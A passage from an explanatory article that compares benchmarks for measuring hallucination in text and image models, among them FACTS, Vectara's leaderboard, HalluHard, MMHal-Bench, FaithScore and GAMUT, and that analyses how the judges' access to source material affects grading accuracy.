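On its own, such a strict rule would reward vague answers. Suppose the user asks why a company's revenue fell and the model replies that the report discusses several factors affecting revenue. The document supports this reply, but it doesn't explain the fall. FACTS Grounding therefore also has the judges check whether each answer adequately addresses the request, and it disqualifies those that don't. An answer can fail because it is unsupported, unhelpful or both, so the final score doesn't measure hallucination alone.

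Version 2 of the test uses improved judges. In results Cheng and colleagues published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, and o4-mini came last with 29.3%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 69.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Gemini 3 Pro's greater knowledge evidently didn't help it keep to a document, since it scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on FACTS Parametric, which tests memory (76.4% against 30.7%).

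### Vectara's leaderboard and its detector

Vectara, a company that sells AI tools for searching business documents, has run a public hallucination leaderboard since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Vectara employees, describes how it works. Each model summarises articles from sources such as BBC News, CNN and Wikipedia, using only the information in each article. A small detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) then checks each summary against its article, and the model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags. By 2025, the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

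Half of the original articles had no more than about 217 words and a quarter had no more than 42, which leaves little to summarise. The leaderboard tracks refusals by counting replies of five words or fewer, but this doesn't catch a model that copies the article's first sentence, which would be safe but not very useful. Vectara has since launched a version of the leaderboard with a larger and harder set of articles.

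The detector is also weak. Tamber and colleagues tested HHEM-2.1-Open, the version behind the leaderboard at the time, on four collections of summaries that people had labelled. When it read whole summaries, its balanced accuracy averaged 65.8%, where guessing would give 50%. It scored only 52.6% on FaithBench, a somewhat unfair test because its designers chose articles on which several detectors, including HHEM, often disagreed. But HHEM averaged only about 70% on the other three collections. GPT-4o with its best prompt did better, averaging 77.4% over all four, but still made many mistakes.

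### Showing the judge other people's corrections

Tamber and colleagues' alternative, FaithJudge, gives a language model examples of errors in other summaries of the same article. The examples come from FaithBench, which has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models. People marked the unsupported passages in every summary. To judge one summary, FaithJudge uses the article and the other nine marked summaries, which indicate the details that models tend to get wrong in that article.

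With the examples, FaithJudge, using OpenAI's o3-mini, reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with at most 68.8% without them. Two combinations of several judges' votes scored lower, at 80.7% and 80.2%.

The 84.0% figure excludes about a fifth of the summaries, which people had labelled benign or questionable. A benign addition is true but not in the article, like the remark in the Belfast example that the city is in the United Kingdom.

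| Label that people gave the summary | Flagged by FaithJudge | Passed by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted hallucination | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign addition | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent with the article | 27 | 176 |

The accuracy figure is the average of 322/396 and 176/203, from the first and last rows. FaithJudge flagged 40% of the summaries with benign additions and passed the rest, so its results don't settle the dispute over whether true additions count as hallucinations.

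FaithJudge also needs human corrections for every article, which makes it hard to extend to new documents. Tamber and colleagues used an existing labelled dataset to add question answering and descriptions of structured data. Vectara runs the FaithJudge leaderboard alongside the HHEM one.

### Does the judge need separate claims?

When a document is supplied, the tester can ask the judge about the whole answer without splitting it into claims. Tamber and colleagues tested both methods on the same four collections. The table gives the average balanced accuracy. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama were given the FACTS Grounding prompt when they judged whole summaries.

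| Detector or judge | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 72.3% | 74.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 72.1% | 75.0% |

Splitting helped these smaller models and hurt the larger ones. One explanation is that a strong judge can handle a whole summary and benefits from the context, whereas a weak one does better with a single claim at a time. For the four language models in the lower rows, the prompt wording also changed, so splitting may not account for all of the difference. Even if whole-answer judging is more accurate, it gives only one verdict per summary, so testers who want the share of false claims still have to split each summary into claims.

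### HalluHard: following the citations

Most questions don't come with a document to check the answer against, and testers rarely know what a model read during training. In *HalluHard*, Fan and colleagues address this with a prompt that requires the model to cite sources in the text for its factual claims, except in the coding questions. There are 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

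The judge, GPT-5 mini, receives one claim at a time and checks two things:

- **Reference:** does the cited source exist, and are its details correct?
- **Content:** does the source support what the model wrote?

To find out, it runs up to five rounds of searches and opens web pages and PDFs instead of relying on snippets. A program then picks out the most relevant passages, up to roughly 1,500 words. If the judge still can't decide, the claim goes to a model that can search the web for itself. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails:

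hallucination rate = hallucinated claims ÷ claims that the judge could verify

In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model cites the SimpleQA paper for the statement that the benchmark covers diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists and the benchmark's topics are diverse, but its designers required answers that don't change over time, so the part about time-sensitive knowledge is wrong. A judge that only confirmed the paper's existence would have missed the error.

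For coding, the judge reads the whole answer and fails it if any package, function or argument doesn't exist. The average in the last row below therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate.

| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% | 46.0% |
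| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.1% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.9% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% | 31.7% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% | 61.9% |

These models date from late 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026. The figures also don't mean that 84% of what Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about research was false. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, which Fan and colleagues describe as similar to those for research and medicine, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, even the year, and the content fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination, and a model without search has to produce every citation from memory.

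Search eliminated most of the faulty references, but many claims remained unsupported. On the research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of faulty references fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, while the share of its claims that the cited source did not support fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also noticed that Claude cited encyclopedias more often than GPT, which favored research papers. Part of Claude's lead with search may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier for the model to read.

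Hallucinations became more common in later answers on the three subjects with citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. They found that GPT-5.2 later repeated 34 of the 166 incorrect references in its first answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 repeated only 10 of 256. Repetition may be part of the cause, but the follow-up questions could also be harder than the opening ones. In coding, hallucinations became less common in later answers, apparently because users' requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. The follow-up questions depend on what each model has written, so different models don't answer exactly the same questions.

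To keep costs down, the judge checks at most five randomly chosen claims per answer. Fan and colleagues argue that this also reduces the advantage of writing fewer, less informative claims. Random sampling stops a long answer from counting more than a short one, but it doesn't change the expected share of bad claims. A model that gave three safe, well-sourced claims in every answer would still score 0%.

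To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours labelling ten answers containing just over 120 claims. The judge agreed with the students' joint labels on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content. SAFE agreed with the joint labels on 81.8% of content, and the students agreed with each other on 92.5%. Opening the full sources probably helps, but the gap between the two judges is only about seven claims, all from one subject.

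### Should models have search during a test?

Many people use chat models that can search, so a test without search may measure errors they would never see. Two charts that OpenAI released with GPT-5 in 2025, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, show how much search can matter. They give the share of claims that were false on the FActScore biographies and on LongFact, the set of prompts that came with SAFE.

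| Share of false claims | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking, LongFact concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| o3, LongFact concepts | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| o3, FActScore biographies | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Nearly a quarter of o3's biographical claims were false without search, but someone using it with search would have met far fewer errors.

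Fan and colleagues found that models with search still did badly on harder questions, which weakens the argument that search can make a test too easy to separate good models from better ones. Their SimpleQA result supports that argument, since GPT-5 Thinking reached 95.1% with search, close to the limit set by the benchmark's faulty questions. Search also didn't always lower the hallucination rate, which rose by about two points for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and about three for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding.

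A more lasting problem is that each company has its own search tool, so a difference between two models may come from the tools. Fan and colleagues couldn't test Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links that Google's tool returned. FACTS Search avoids differences between tools by giving every model the same search engine, but then it no longer tests the product people use.

A company that uses a model without search needs the rate measured without search, while someone using a chatbot that searches the web needs the rate measured with it. Developers can easily publish both, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

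### What OpenAI reports about its own models

Developers also measure factual errors on prompts based on real use. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations and used a judge with web access.

| | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
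| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.2 had 34% fewer answers with major errors than GPT-5.1, but only 21% fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had more of them than GPT-5. Reports of a 30–40% improvement depend on using GPT-5.1 as the baseline.

The 0.8% is also far below the same model's failure rate on *HalluHard*, where 36–53% of its claims failed on the three subjects with citations, even with search. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI used prompts that resemble ordinary conversations, many of which are probably easy, while Fan and colleagues chose specialist subjects and counted citation errors. A user should expect a rate closer to 0.8% when asking for a recipe and closer to 36–53% when asking for a literature review.

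Even a developer's own figure for a single model can change within hours. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the first version, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in the original figures and about a fifth in the temporary ones.

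OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. That is a reasonable explanation for a score near 50%, but a few points is as large as a rate of 4.2%. Knowing the number of test items would help readers judge the change. The margin of error around 4.2% would be almost three points with 200 answers and about half a point with 5,000. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers Forlini interviewed, pointed out that the system card doesn't give the number of items and barely describes the test.

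Comparing figures from different releases is riskier still. OpenAI cautions in the safety-test section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because its graders, datasets and policies change. The same applies to hallucination rates if the judge or prompts have changed. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at the data company Snorkel AI, told Forlini that last-minute score changes are normal before a launch, but that companies should state what changed in the test when they revise a number.

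## Grading long answers about images

Claim-by-claim scoring checks each claim against a reference, and no single reference is enough for a long answer about an image. Suppose a user shows a model a photograph of a smokestack and asks what environmental concerns it raises. The model replies that the stack is emitting smoke, that the smoke contains sulphur dioxide, and that sulphur dioxide can damage the lungs. The photograph shows the smoke, and a medical textbook could confirm the claim about lungs, but neither shows whether this stack emits sulphur dioxide. CHAIR, which checks captions against COCO's 80 object types, could not score any of these claims because smoke and smokestacks aren't on its list.

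### MMHal-Bench: 96 questions and a text-only judge

The smokestack question comes from the judge's instructions for MMHal-Bench, an early test of open-ended answers about images. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, a paper mainly about a training method. The test has 96 image-question pairs, 12 for each of eight types, such as counting, comparison and questions about absent objects. One question is whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry, although the bread has no jam. Sun and colleagues picked questions that made one version of LLaVA hallucinate, so the test is especially hard for that model.

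The judge was GPT-4, whose developer interface accepted only text at the time. For each item it received the question, the model's answer, a person's reference answer and a few labels for the image, such as "Tree, Tower". It then gave a rating from 0 to 6:

| | No hallucination | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Very informative, with good analysis | 6 | – |
| Very informative | 5 | 2 |
| Somewhat informative | 4 | 1 |
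| Not informative | 3 | 0 |

This works when the reference answer settles the question. If the reference gives two cats and the model counts one, the judge doesn't need the photograph. It works less well for details the reference leaves out. In one example from the instructions, the reference describes a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach, and the model writes that the dog is brown and lying near the water. This is labelled a hallucination in the instructions because the photograph shows no water. Whoever wrote that explanation had seen the photograph, but a judge with only the labels and the reference has no text that rules out water or gives the dog's colour. It has to either flag details that may be true or pass details that may be false.

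The judge checks claims from outside knowledge even less. Its instructions treat a long answer about the smokestack's pollutants as free of hallucination and say such analysis is welcome if it contains no false claims. The judge has no source for checking the claims, so a wrong pollutant would pass unless GPT-4 happened to recognize the error.

GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer contained a hallucination, but even a judge that flagged every answer would have agreed with them roughly 70% of the time, because hallucinations were common. The comparison used answers from two models, and GPT-4 found hallucinations in 84% of one model's answers and 61% of the other's.

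The average rating also mixes accuracy with informativeness. A model that replied "I can't tell from the picture" to every question should average 3, which is higher than any of the 11 models in the 2023 results. The highest average was 2.53, from the larger LLaVA-RLHF model, which Sun and colleagues trained with their method. Before that training, the model averaged 2.43 but had a slightly lower hallucination rate, 55% against 57%. The higher average therefore came from more informative answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that short or evasive answers can score well.

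Researchers still use the test. Jana and colleagues ran the same 96 questions in 2026 with GPT-4o as the judge, so their scores aren't comparable with the 2023 ones. With so few questions, a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

### FaithScore: checking each claim against the image

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) used the image itself as the reference in *FaithScore*. Their method has three steps:

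1. ChatGPT labels each part of the answer as descriptive or analytical. "The stack is emitting smoke" is descriptive, while a remark about lung disease is analytical.
2. ChatGPT splits the descriptive parts into claims about objects, relations, colours, counts and other details.
3. A second model, which receives the image, decides whether the image supports each claim.

The score is the share of these claims that the image supports. The method needs no reference answer, so testers can run it on any photograph. But its first step drops the analytical parts of the answer, so a false statement about lung disease doesn't affect the score. The score also doesn't count omissions. Jing and colleagues suggest reporting the average answer length alongside it.

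LLaVA-1.5 was the most accurate of the seven options for checking claims, matching people's labels on 85.1% of 1,380 claims. Jing and colleagues then used it to compare six models, and LLaVA-1.5 itself ranked first, with 14.3% of its claims judged unsupported. It was therefore grading its own answers, and its error rate as a checker was about as high as the hallucination rate it was measuring.

The choice of unit affected the ranking here too. When Jing and colleagues counted descriptive parts with at least one false claim instead of individual claims, the original LLaVA fell from second to fourth and mPLUG-Owl rose from fourth to second.

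FaithScore had a correlation of 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR. Part of this advantage exists because Jing and colleagues obtained the ratings by nearly the same procedure that FaithScore uses. Annotators corrected claims that ChatGPT had extracted and marked the false ones, and the share of false claims determined the rating. CHAIR counts only objects, and the comparison still shows that this misses most of what people mark as false in long answers.

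### FACTS Multimodal: two verdicts for each answer

Google's FACTS Multimodal tests for errors and omissions, and covers both visible details and outside knowledge. Cheng and colleagues collected 711 public and 811 private questions. In the public set, 45.7% ask for a description or caption and 20.0% ask the model to recognise something. The rest involve tasks such as reading charts, reasoning and transcribing text. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the data-science platform Kaggle holds the private questions and runs the models, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

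For each question, people wrote a rubric that separates *essential* facts, which a satisfactory answer needs, from *non-essential* ones, which are relevant background. A judge then gives two verdicts:

- **Coverage:** does the answer include the essential facts?
- **No-Contradiction:** is the answer free of claims that contradict the rubric, common knowledge or the image?

An answer counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the rubric. Non-essential facts can't earn credit, but contradicting one fails the answer. For example, a model's description of an alphabet mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it placed the artist's signature in white on the mural. According to a non-essential fact in the rubric, the name is in black below the mural.

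It is less clear how complete an answer must be to pass. When Cheng and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts on coverage with human verdicts, they set the cutoff at 50% of the essential facts. If the leaderboard uses the same cutoff, an answer can pass with several essential facts missing.

### The locomotive

One question shows a photograph of a locomotive and asks, "What is this and what year was it introduced?" The rubric and the model's answer compare as follows:

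| | Rubric | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Locomotive 2203 of the Sonora–Baja California railway (essential) | The same, and an example of a type called the EMD FT |
| Year | Introduced in 1949 (essential) | Type introduced in 1939, this engine built in 1945 |
| Location | National Museum of Mexican Railways (non-essential) | The same museum, in Puebla |
| Appearance | Orange, with "2203" on the front, on a sunny day (non-essential) | – |
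| Sale | – | Sold to the railway in 1964 |

The judge found that the answer covered one of the two essential facts, or 50%. It also found a clear contradiction, reasoning that both 1939 and 1945 conflict with 1949.

The judge was wrong about 1939, because a type of locomotive can go on sale ten years before a particular engine enters service. The date 1945 is harder to assess because "introduced" is ambiguous. If it means that the engine was new in 1949, then 1945 contradicts the rubric. If it means that the engine joined the railway in 1949, the engine could have been built in 1945, but the 1964 sale, which the judge didn't mention, contradicts the rubric.

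The rubric may also be wrong. The manufacturer built the FT only from 1939 to 1945, so if the model identified the type correctly, this engine can't have been new in 1949. The question is ambiguous too, since people usually speak of introducing a type rather than a single engine. The contradiction verdict follows from one reading of the rubric, but calling the contradiction "clear" was too strong.

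This one date counts against the answer twice, because the answer both lacks an essential fact and contradicts it. If the model had given only the engine's name, the missing date would count only once, because the answer would be incomplete without contradicting anything.

### Which models leave things out and which get things wrong

The table gives results from December 2025. The last two columns are Coverage minus accuracy and No-Contradiction minus accuracy. Both calculations treat each score as the share of answers that passed.

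| | Accuracy | Coverage | No-Contradiction | Complete but contradictory | Incomplete but not contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 68.4% | 57.3% | 22.3% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 59.9% | 64.7% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 41.5% | 58.8% | 65.1% | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| o3 | 39.9% | 62.2% | 55.7% | 22.3% | 15.8% |
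| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 62.1% | 51.1% | 22.9% | 11.9% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 57.8% | 32.0% | 32.1% | 6.3% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that Gemini models include more of the essential facts, while GPT models make fewer contradictions. This holds for GPT-5 and its variants, but o3 made more contradictions than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Answer length could produce the same pattern, since a longer answer has more chances to include an essential fact and also more chances to make a mistake that causes the whole answer to fail.

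Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are only 2.8 points apart on accuracy, with margins of error of about 3.5 points each, and the judge's own mistakes add to the uncertainty. The models differ more in how they fail. When an answer failed only one verdict, GPT-5 had more often left something out, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had more often included the essential facts along with a contradiction. Accuracy counts both failures equally. Someone who can't check the answer would probably prefer GPT-5's omissions, because a missing fact is often easier to notice than a false one.

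The top score had not changed by late March 2026, when The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that tracks AI benchmarks, reported the leaders on Kaggle's leaderboards.

| | Leader, December 2025 | Leader, late March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Multimodal | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.9% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46.86% |
| FACTS Grounding | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 74.2% | GPT-5.2, 76.17% |
| Whole suite | Gemini 3 Pro, 68.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 67.71% |

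The last row comes from another issue of The Aggregate Digest. The suite's leading overall score was lower in March, so Kaggle must have rescored or removed Gemini 3 Pro's December entry. The March results are also more than eight months old.

### Questions with many good answers

A list of essential facts works well for grading answers to a question with one right answer, such as the genus of a butterfly. It works less well for a question like which dishes use an ingredient, because two answers could name different dishes and be equally good. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem and introduces GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta. GAMUT has 1,813 questions about everyday things such as food, plants and vehicles, and about 80% of the source photographs came from smart glasses.

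GAMUT's rubrics can require a minimum number of items from a list, steps in the right order, or a comparison. A fixed procedure turns these requirements into an average of 15 simple checks per question. For instance, one check may require at least two of seven listed dishes, with a smaller reward for each extra dish. Ninety-eight percent of the questions needed at least one item that was more than an isolated fact.

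The judge marks each check as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. If *m*, *p*, *s* and *c* are the numbers of checks with each mark, then

score = (*m* + 0.5*p* − 2*c*) / (*m* + *p* + *s* + 2*c*)

In GAMUT, an answer that meets three of five checks and misses the other two scores 3/5, or 60%. If it contradicts one of those two instead of missing it, the contradiction counts double and the score falls to (3 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 2), or 17%. GAMUT calculates this score separately for critical, valuable and background facts, then combines the three scores with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

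| | GAMUT score | Checks met | Missing | Contradicted | Score when the text names the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7% | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 33.0% | 39.4% | 39.8% | 8.7% | 47.2% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL met almost the same share of checks, but Qwen3-VL scored nearly ten points lower, mostly because it contradicted about twice as many. As in FACTS, Gemini left out less than GPT. But GPT-5.4 didn't contradict fewer checks than Gemini, so that part of the FACTS pattern may not hold for newer models or other questions.

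The contradiction rate is much lower in GAMUT than in FACTS Multimodal, but the two rates aren't comparable because GAMUT counts single checks and FACTS counts whole answers.

The last column comes from a version without images, in which the question names the subject. This helps separate recognising a dish from knowing how to cook it. Chen and colleagues describe the gain as roughly constant across models, but it ranged from 6.8 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22.3 for GPT-4o, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from third place to fifth. The text version also leaves out the check for identifying the subject, so the two scores are based on slightly different rubrics.

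Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's questions and rubrics, served as the main judge, and ranked first. People revised the rubrics, and Claude Opus 4.8 produced the same ranking as judge. But both judges used the same rubrics, so their agreement can't show whether the rubrics favour the kinds of facts Gemini tends to mention.

### False statements that the rubric doesn't mention

A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so it can't cover every claim a model might invent. The locomotive answer, for example, includes the claim that the railway bought the engine in 1964. The rubric doesn't mention a sale, the photograph can't show one, and the date isn't common knowledge. If the claim were wrong, FACTS Multimodal would probably miss the error, and a reader might repeat it.

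A judge can similarly miss errors about visible details. Cheng and colleagues asked people to check long image descriptions sentence by sentence. One description claimed that a toy pig had black hooves on its front and back feet, but a checker noted that the back hooves are pink and the front ones are out of view. If a rubric didn't mention hooves, the judge could find this error only by examining the image correctly.

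GAMUT is more exposed to this problem because its judge looks only at the listed checks. Naming a dish that isn't on the list doesn't change the score, whether the rubric missed a good example or the model invented the dish. A model can therefore add any number of claims outside the rubric without losing points, so GAMUT's contradiction figures measure only errors about the expected facts.

Longer rubrics would catch more, but they could also contain more mistakes. While preparing GAMUT, Chen and colleagues corrected 12 items with a misidentified subject or an ambiguous question and dropped 30 for which they couldn't write a sound rubric. A better remedy would be to keep the rubric for measuring omissions and check a random sample of the answer's other claims, using the image for visible details and a web search for claims such as the 1964 sale.

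## What a judge must be shown to recognise an error

Some errors can't be seen from the answer alone. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a user who asked an AI system what an extra storey on a house costs on average. The system looked up three passages, one of which gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot, possibly rising to $400 or $500, but it replied that it couldn't work out the cost from them. Read on its own, the reply looks like a sensible abstention, and a judge that read only the answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the same judge could also read the passages, it flagged the answer.

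The annotators had also marked this answer as contradicting its source. Their label could be disputed, since a price per square foot is not the average cost of a whole extension, but settling that also requires reading the passages.

Kumar and colleagues call a judge *informed* if it has the material that the answer had to respect, and *blind* if it does not. This material may be a document, a set of passages or the user's instructions.

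### Why a better judge can't fill the gap

Imagine two versions of the house question. In one, the passages give a price, so the answer is wrong. In the other, they don't mention prices, so the same answer is right. A blind judge receives identical text in both cases and has no basis for treating them differently. If it flags the answer with probability *f* in one case, it does so with probability *f* in the other. Its balanced accuracy is then

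(*f* + (1 − *f*)) / 2 = 0.5

whatever the value of *f*. A different prompt or a more capable model can change *f*, but the judge will still do no better than chance.

Real answers usually contain more clues to their errors. Some contradict themselves, and others conflict with what the judge learned in training. For example, a judge can confirm without a source that Marie Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. Such knowledge is more useful for checking factuality than grounding, because knowing typical building costs doesn't reveal what three particular passages contain.

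A judge still needs the source, however closely it examines the answer. When Kumar and colleagues gave a blind judge a tool for finding self-contradictions, the share of marked errors it found fell from 65% to 30%, though it also made fewer false complaints. Most of the answers were internally consistent and wrong only about their sources.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on seven public datasets. In the main comparisons, they kept the model the same and changed only the block of text in the prompt that held the source. The main judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the table shows its balanced accuracy on five tasks.

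| Task | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about documents (LLM-AggreFact) | 57.5% | 79.5% |
| Sentences in news summaries (FRANK) | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| Short answers to questions (HaluEval) | 64.5% | 85.2% |
| Replies in a dialogue (HaluEval) | 61.4% | 63.9% |
| Summaries of long documents (HaluEval) | 68.9% | 70.0% |

The first row covers 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Kumar and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on these claims. The three judges scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the documents and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but even the best score without the documents was almost 19 points below the worst score with them. None of the three is among the strongest models of December 2026, and a model that knows more might do better without the documents.

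On news summaries, the blind judge flagged 93% of the sentences with errors, but also 80% of the correct sentences. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences with errors and 31% of the correct ones. The article therefore helped by reducing false alarms, although anyone measuring only recall would have concluded that it made the judge worse.

Showing the judge the source text helped only a little with dialogue and long documents. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge couldn't make good use of such long sources. On translations from English, the source text lowered the share of errors found, by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian. They think it led the judge to focus on whether the translation kept the meaning, in languages the judge handles less well than English.

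### How strong this evidence is

On the RAGTruth dataset, the measured benefit of showing a judge the source depended heavily on the scoring method. Annotators had marked the exact words that were wrong, but the judges wrote their complaints as free text. Kumar and colleagues first used a small language model to decide whether each complaint referred to a marked error. By this method, the judge without the source found 65% of the errors and the judge with it found 91%. When they instead checked whether the words each judge quoted overlapped with the marked words, the figures were 95% without the source and 92% with it.

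The first method is probably more accurate, because the second favours a judge that quotes nearly everything, but no person checked the matches. The results on the 1,100 claims are stronger evidence because they need no matching. RAGTruth's own scoring method, which also penalises false complaints, supports the same conclusion, with an F1 of 0.217 for Opus without the source and 0.336 for Gemini 2.5 Flash with it.

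Kumar and colleagues, who work at a company called Hosho, wrote down 83 predictions with numerical thresholds before running the relevant experiments. They tested 81, and the results met the threshold for 32 and went in the predicted direction for 50. Many of the failures were attempts to predict exact effects from a theory of control systems. Most of the comparisons between blind and informed judges came out as predicted. The researchers kept their predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't confirm the dates.

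### A reference answer is not always a substitute

Giving the judge a reference answer instead of the source worked badly on news summaries, where the reference was a correct summary written by a person. Many test designers may be tempted to do this because they already have a reference answer for each question.

| What the judge received with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
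|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5% | 80% |
| Reference summary | 55.2% | 85% |
| Article | 76.9% | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 61.8% | 70% |

Showing the judge the reference along with the article removed 82% of the gain in precision that came from showing it the article alone. This is probably because an article has many acceptable summaries. If a model's summary gives the date of an arrest but the reference omits it, a judge that compares the two finds no support for the date. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relied on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this explanation. The judge in MMHal-Bench has a similar problem when a model mentions a visible detail that the reference answer omits.

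On HaluEval's short questions, the judge scored 91.9% when shown a reference answer, 85.2% when shown the supporting text and 64.5% when shown neither. Each question has one right answer, so a reply that disagrees with the reference is almost certainly wrong. Part of the reference's advantage arises because the correct replies in the dataset repeat it, which makes them easy to pass. Wrong replies allow a fairer comparison, and the gap there was smaller. The judge flagged 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the supporting text.

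### Irrelevant text and the most relevant sentences

Kumar and colleagues also gave the judge the wrong source, taken from another question and about as long as the right one. The share of errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, but its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With the right source, it found 92% of errors and raised 7.5 false alarms per error-free answer. The wrong source led the judge to flag more errors overall, and some of the extra flags matched real errors by chance.

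A judge can easily flag the right item for the wrong reason, so a correct flag is weak evidence that the judge understood the problem. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore gives judges a deliberately incomplete record and scores their reasons.

Even the user's question can make a blind judge less accurate. When Kumar and colleagues removed the question from the prompt for HaluEval's short questions, balanced accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.0%. The judge flagged 54% of correct answers with the question and 20% without it. They suspect that the question led the judge to work out its own answer and mark anything different as wrong. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the question may not explain the whole change.

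An informed judge doesn't need the whole source. In a test on 166 answers, Kumar and colleagues kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the text.

| What the judge received | Errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole source | 92.7% | 3.4 |
| Most relevant 11% | 90.8% | 3.7 |
| Everything except that 11% | 87.0% | Almost three times as many as with the whole source |
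| Whole source, with numbered sentences and required citations | 92.2% | 2.9 |

The judge kept 98% of its recall with the short excerpt, but it also kept 94% when it received everything except the excerpt, so recall is weak evidence that the excerpt mattered. The false complaints are clearer evidence that the relevant sentences mattered, although only 33 of the answers were free of errors. Requiring the judge to cite a numbered sentence for each complaint was an improvement that lowered recall by only half a point.

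Extra text hurt performance less than missing text did. In a separate test, placing the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall from 92% to 87%. Asking the judge to restate a long document before judging a summary also lowered balanced accuracy from 70.0% to 66.5%, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

### When the judge writes its own reference

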